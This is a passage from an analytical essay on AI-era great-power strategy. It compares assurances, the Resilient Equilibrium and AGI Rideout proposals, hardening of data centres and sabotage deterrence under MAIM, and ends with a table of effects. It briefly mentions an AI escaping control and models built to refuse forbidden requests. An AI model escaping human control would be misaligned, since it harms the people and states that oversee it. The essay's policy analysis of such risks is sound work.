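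It is much harder for a state to promise that it won't exploit a future position of dominance. Patell and Guest call one obstacle the *power shift problem*. A promise made today has to restrain a state that, by then, AI may have made far more powerful and that may no longer care what other countries think. They also describe a *type shift problem*, in which the state's intentions change because new leaders take office or the prospect of dominance changes the existing leaders.

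Making sacrifices to reassure rivals doesn't solve either problem. A government that planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more from keeping them calm than a peaceful government would, so it would be willing to make the same sacrifices.

Patell and Guest therefore consider measures that would make it difficult or impossible for a state to use its AI this way. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. IAPS's Delaney suggests requiring models to block attempts to build successors that lack this rule, and to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. But developers can't yet make their models reliably refuse forbidden requests. An adversary would also have to be sure that no secret model lacked the safeguard.

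Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja, who dismiss such promises, leave out the possibility of building trust deliberately. They add that partial reassurance may be enough. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that the United States will achieve dominance and a 60% chance that it would then destroy the Chinese state, for an overall risk of 30%. If American assurances halved the second figure, the overall risk would fall to 15%. China might still distrust the United States but no longer think a preventive attack worthwhile.

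The simplest way for a state to reassure its rivals is to accept the same limit itself. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also restrain its own in exchange for an American slowdown. Sharing benefits could also help. Scher and colleagues propose offering security, and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, to states that join their agreement. These benefits directly raise the value of waiting, and a state can check whether it is receiving them.

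### Making no threat

Under Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally renounce attacks on each other's AI progress. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to work alone, so the proposal adds transparency, better intelligence and restraint in using new AI capabilities. The United States would also keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its society to withstand cyberattacks and other disasters.

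The plan still relies on deterrence, but uses it to prevent an attack. Mazarr argues that guaranteed retaliation kept the peace in the Cold War by making a first strike futile, whereas MAIM makes first strikes a policy.

Frelinger and Mueller propose something similar in their AGI Rideout strategy for the United States. They would make the AI industry and its infrastructure more resilient, and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities as these evolve. They say the strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, not to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

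Neither approach declares a limit on AI development, so neither gives rivals a finish line. Both also reduce the reward for getting ahead and the fear of falling behind, because a country that can survive its rival's new weapons is harder to dominate.

But a recursion could go ahead unopposed. Resilience would help little if the winner gained an advantage that no preparation could withstand, and it might not protect either country from an AI that had escaped control. Mazarr expects a gradual transition but concedes that a single profound threshold could change states' calculations. People who want a red line at recursion believe that recursion is such a threshold.

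Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, want states to avoid any hardening of AI projects that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The comparison with the Cold War supports their position, because a hardened data centre protects the project that rivals fear, whereas submarines protected missiles that a state could use to retaliate.

Delaney lists hardening data centres and committing to severe retaliation against sabotage as policies for people who want the United States to race. Mazarr recommends both to promote stability. A Chinese analyst who saw the United States do both could reasonably suspect that it was preparing to sprint.

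Barnett and Scher point to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences because they might undermine nuclear deterrence. They raise the possibility of a similar ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines. They also note that MAIM needs security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing AI models but weak enough to let rival states spy on and sabotage projects. This standard is awkward because a weakness that lets in a rival state may also let in terrorists.

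States could avoid much of this problem by protecting what a rival's AI might attack while leaving their own most advanced AI research relatively exposed. Stronger power grids, hospitals and nuclear command systems would reduce what a rival could gain by crossing the line, without making recursive self-improvement safer from sabotage. States would have to give up part of what Mazarr recommends, but their defensive policy would look much less like preparation to cross the line.

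The table shows how each design would change the quantities in the timing model if it worked as intended. A dash means little direct effect.

| Design | Completion time | Response time | Prize | Cost of being stopped | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trigger | Longer | Shorter, if chips are easier to watch | – | – | Lower, because of forgone benefits |
| Graded lines | Longer, counted from the first line | Longer, if each step must come in turn | – | Lower for small crossings | Higher, if mild responses preserve permitted work |
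| Continuing consequences | – | – | Smaller | Higher, if they also follow a failed attempt | – |
| Tripwires | – | Shorter | – | – | Lower, if they invite a surprise attack |
| Private declaration | – | – | Less advertised | – | Higher, because stopping is less humiliating |
| Assurances | – | – | – | – | Higher |
| No threat, with resilience | – | Longer, if AI sites are hardened | Smaller | Lower, because rivals renounce sabotage | Higher |
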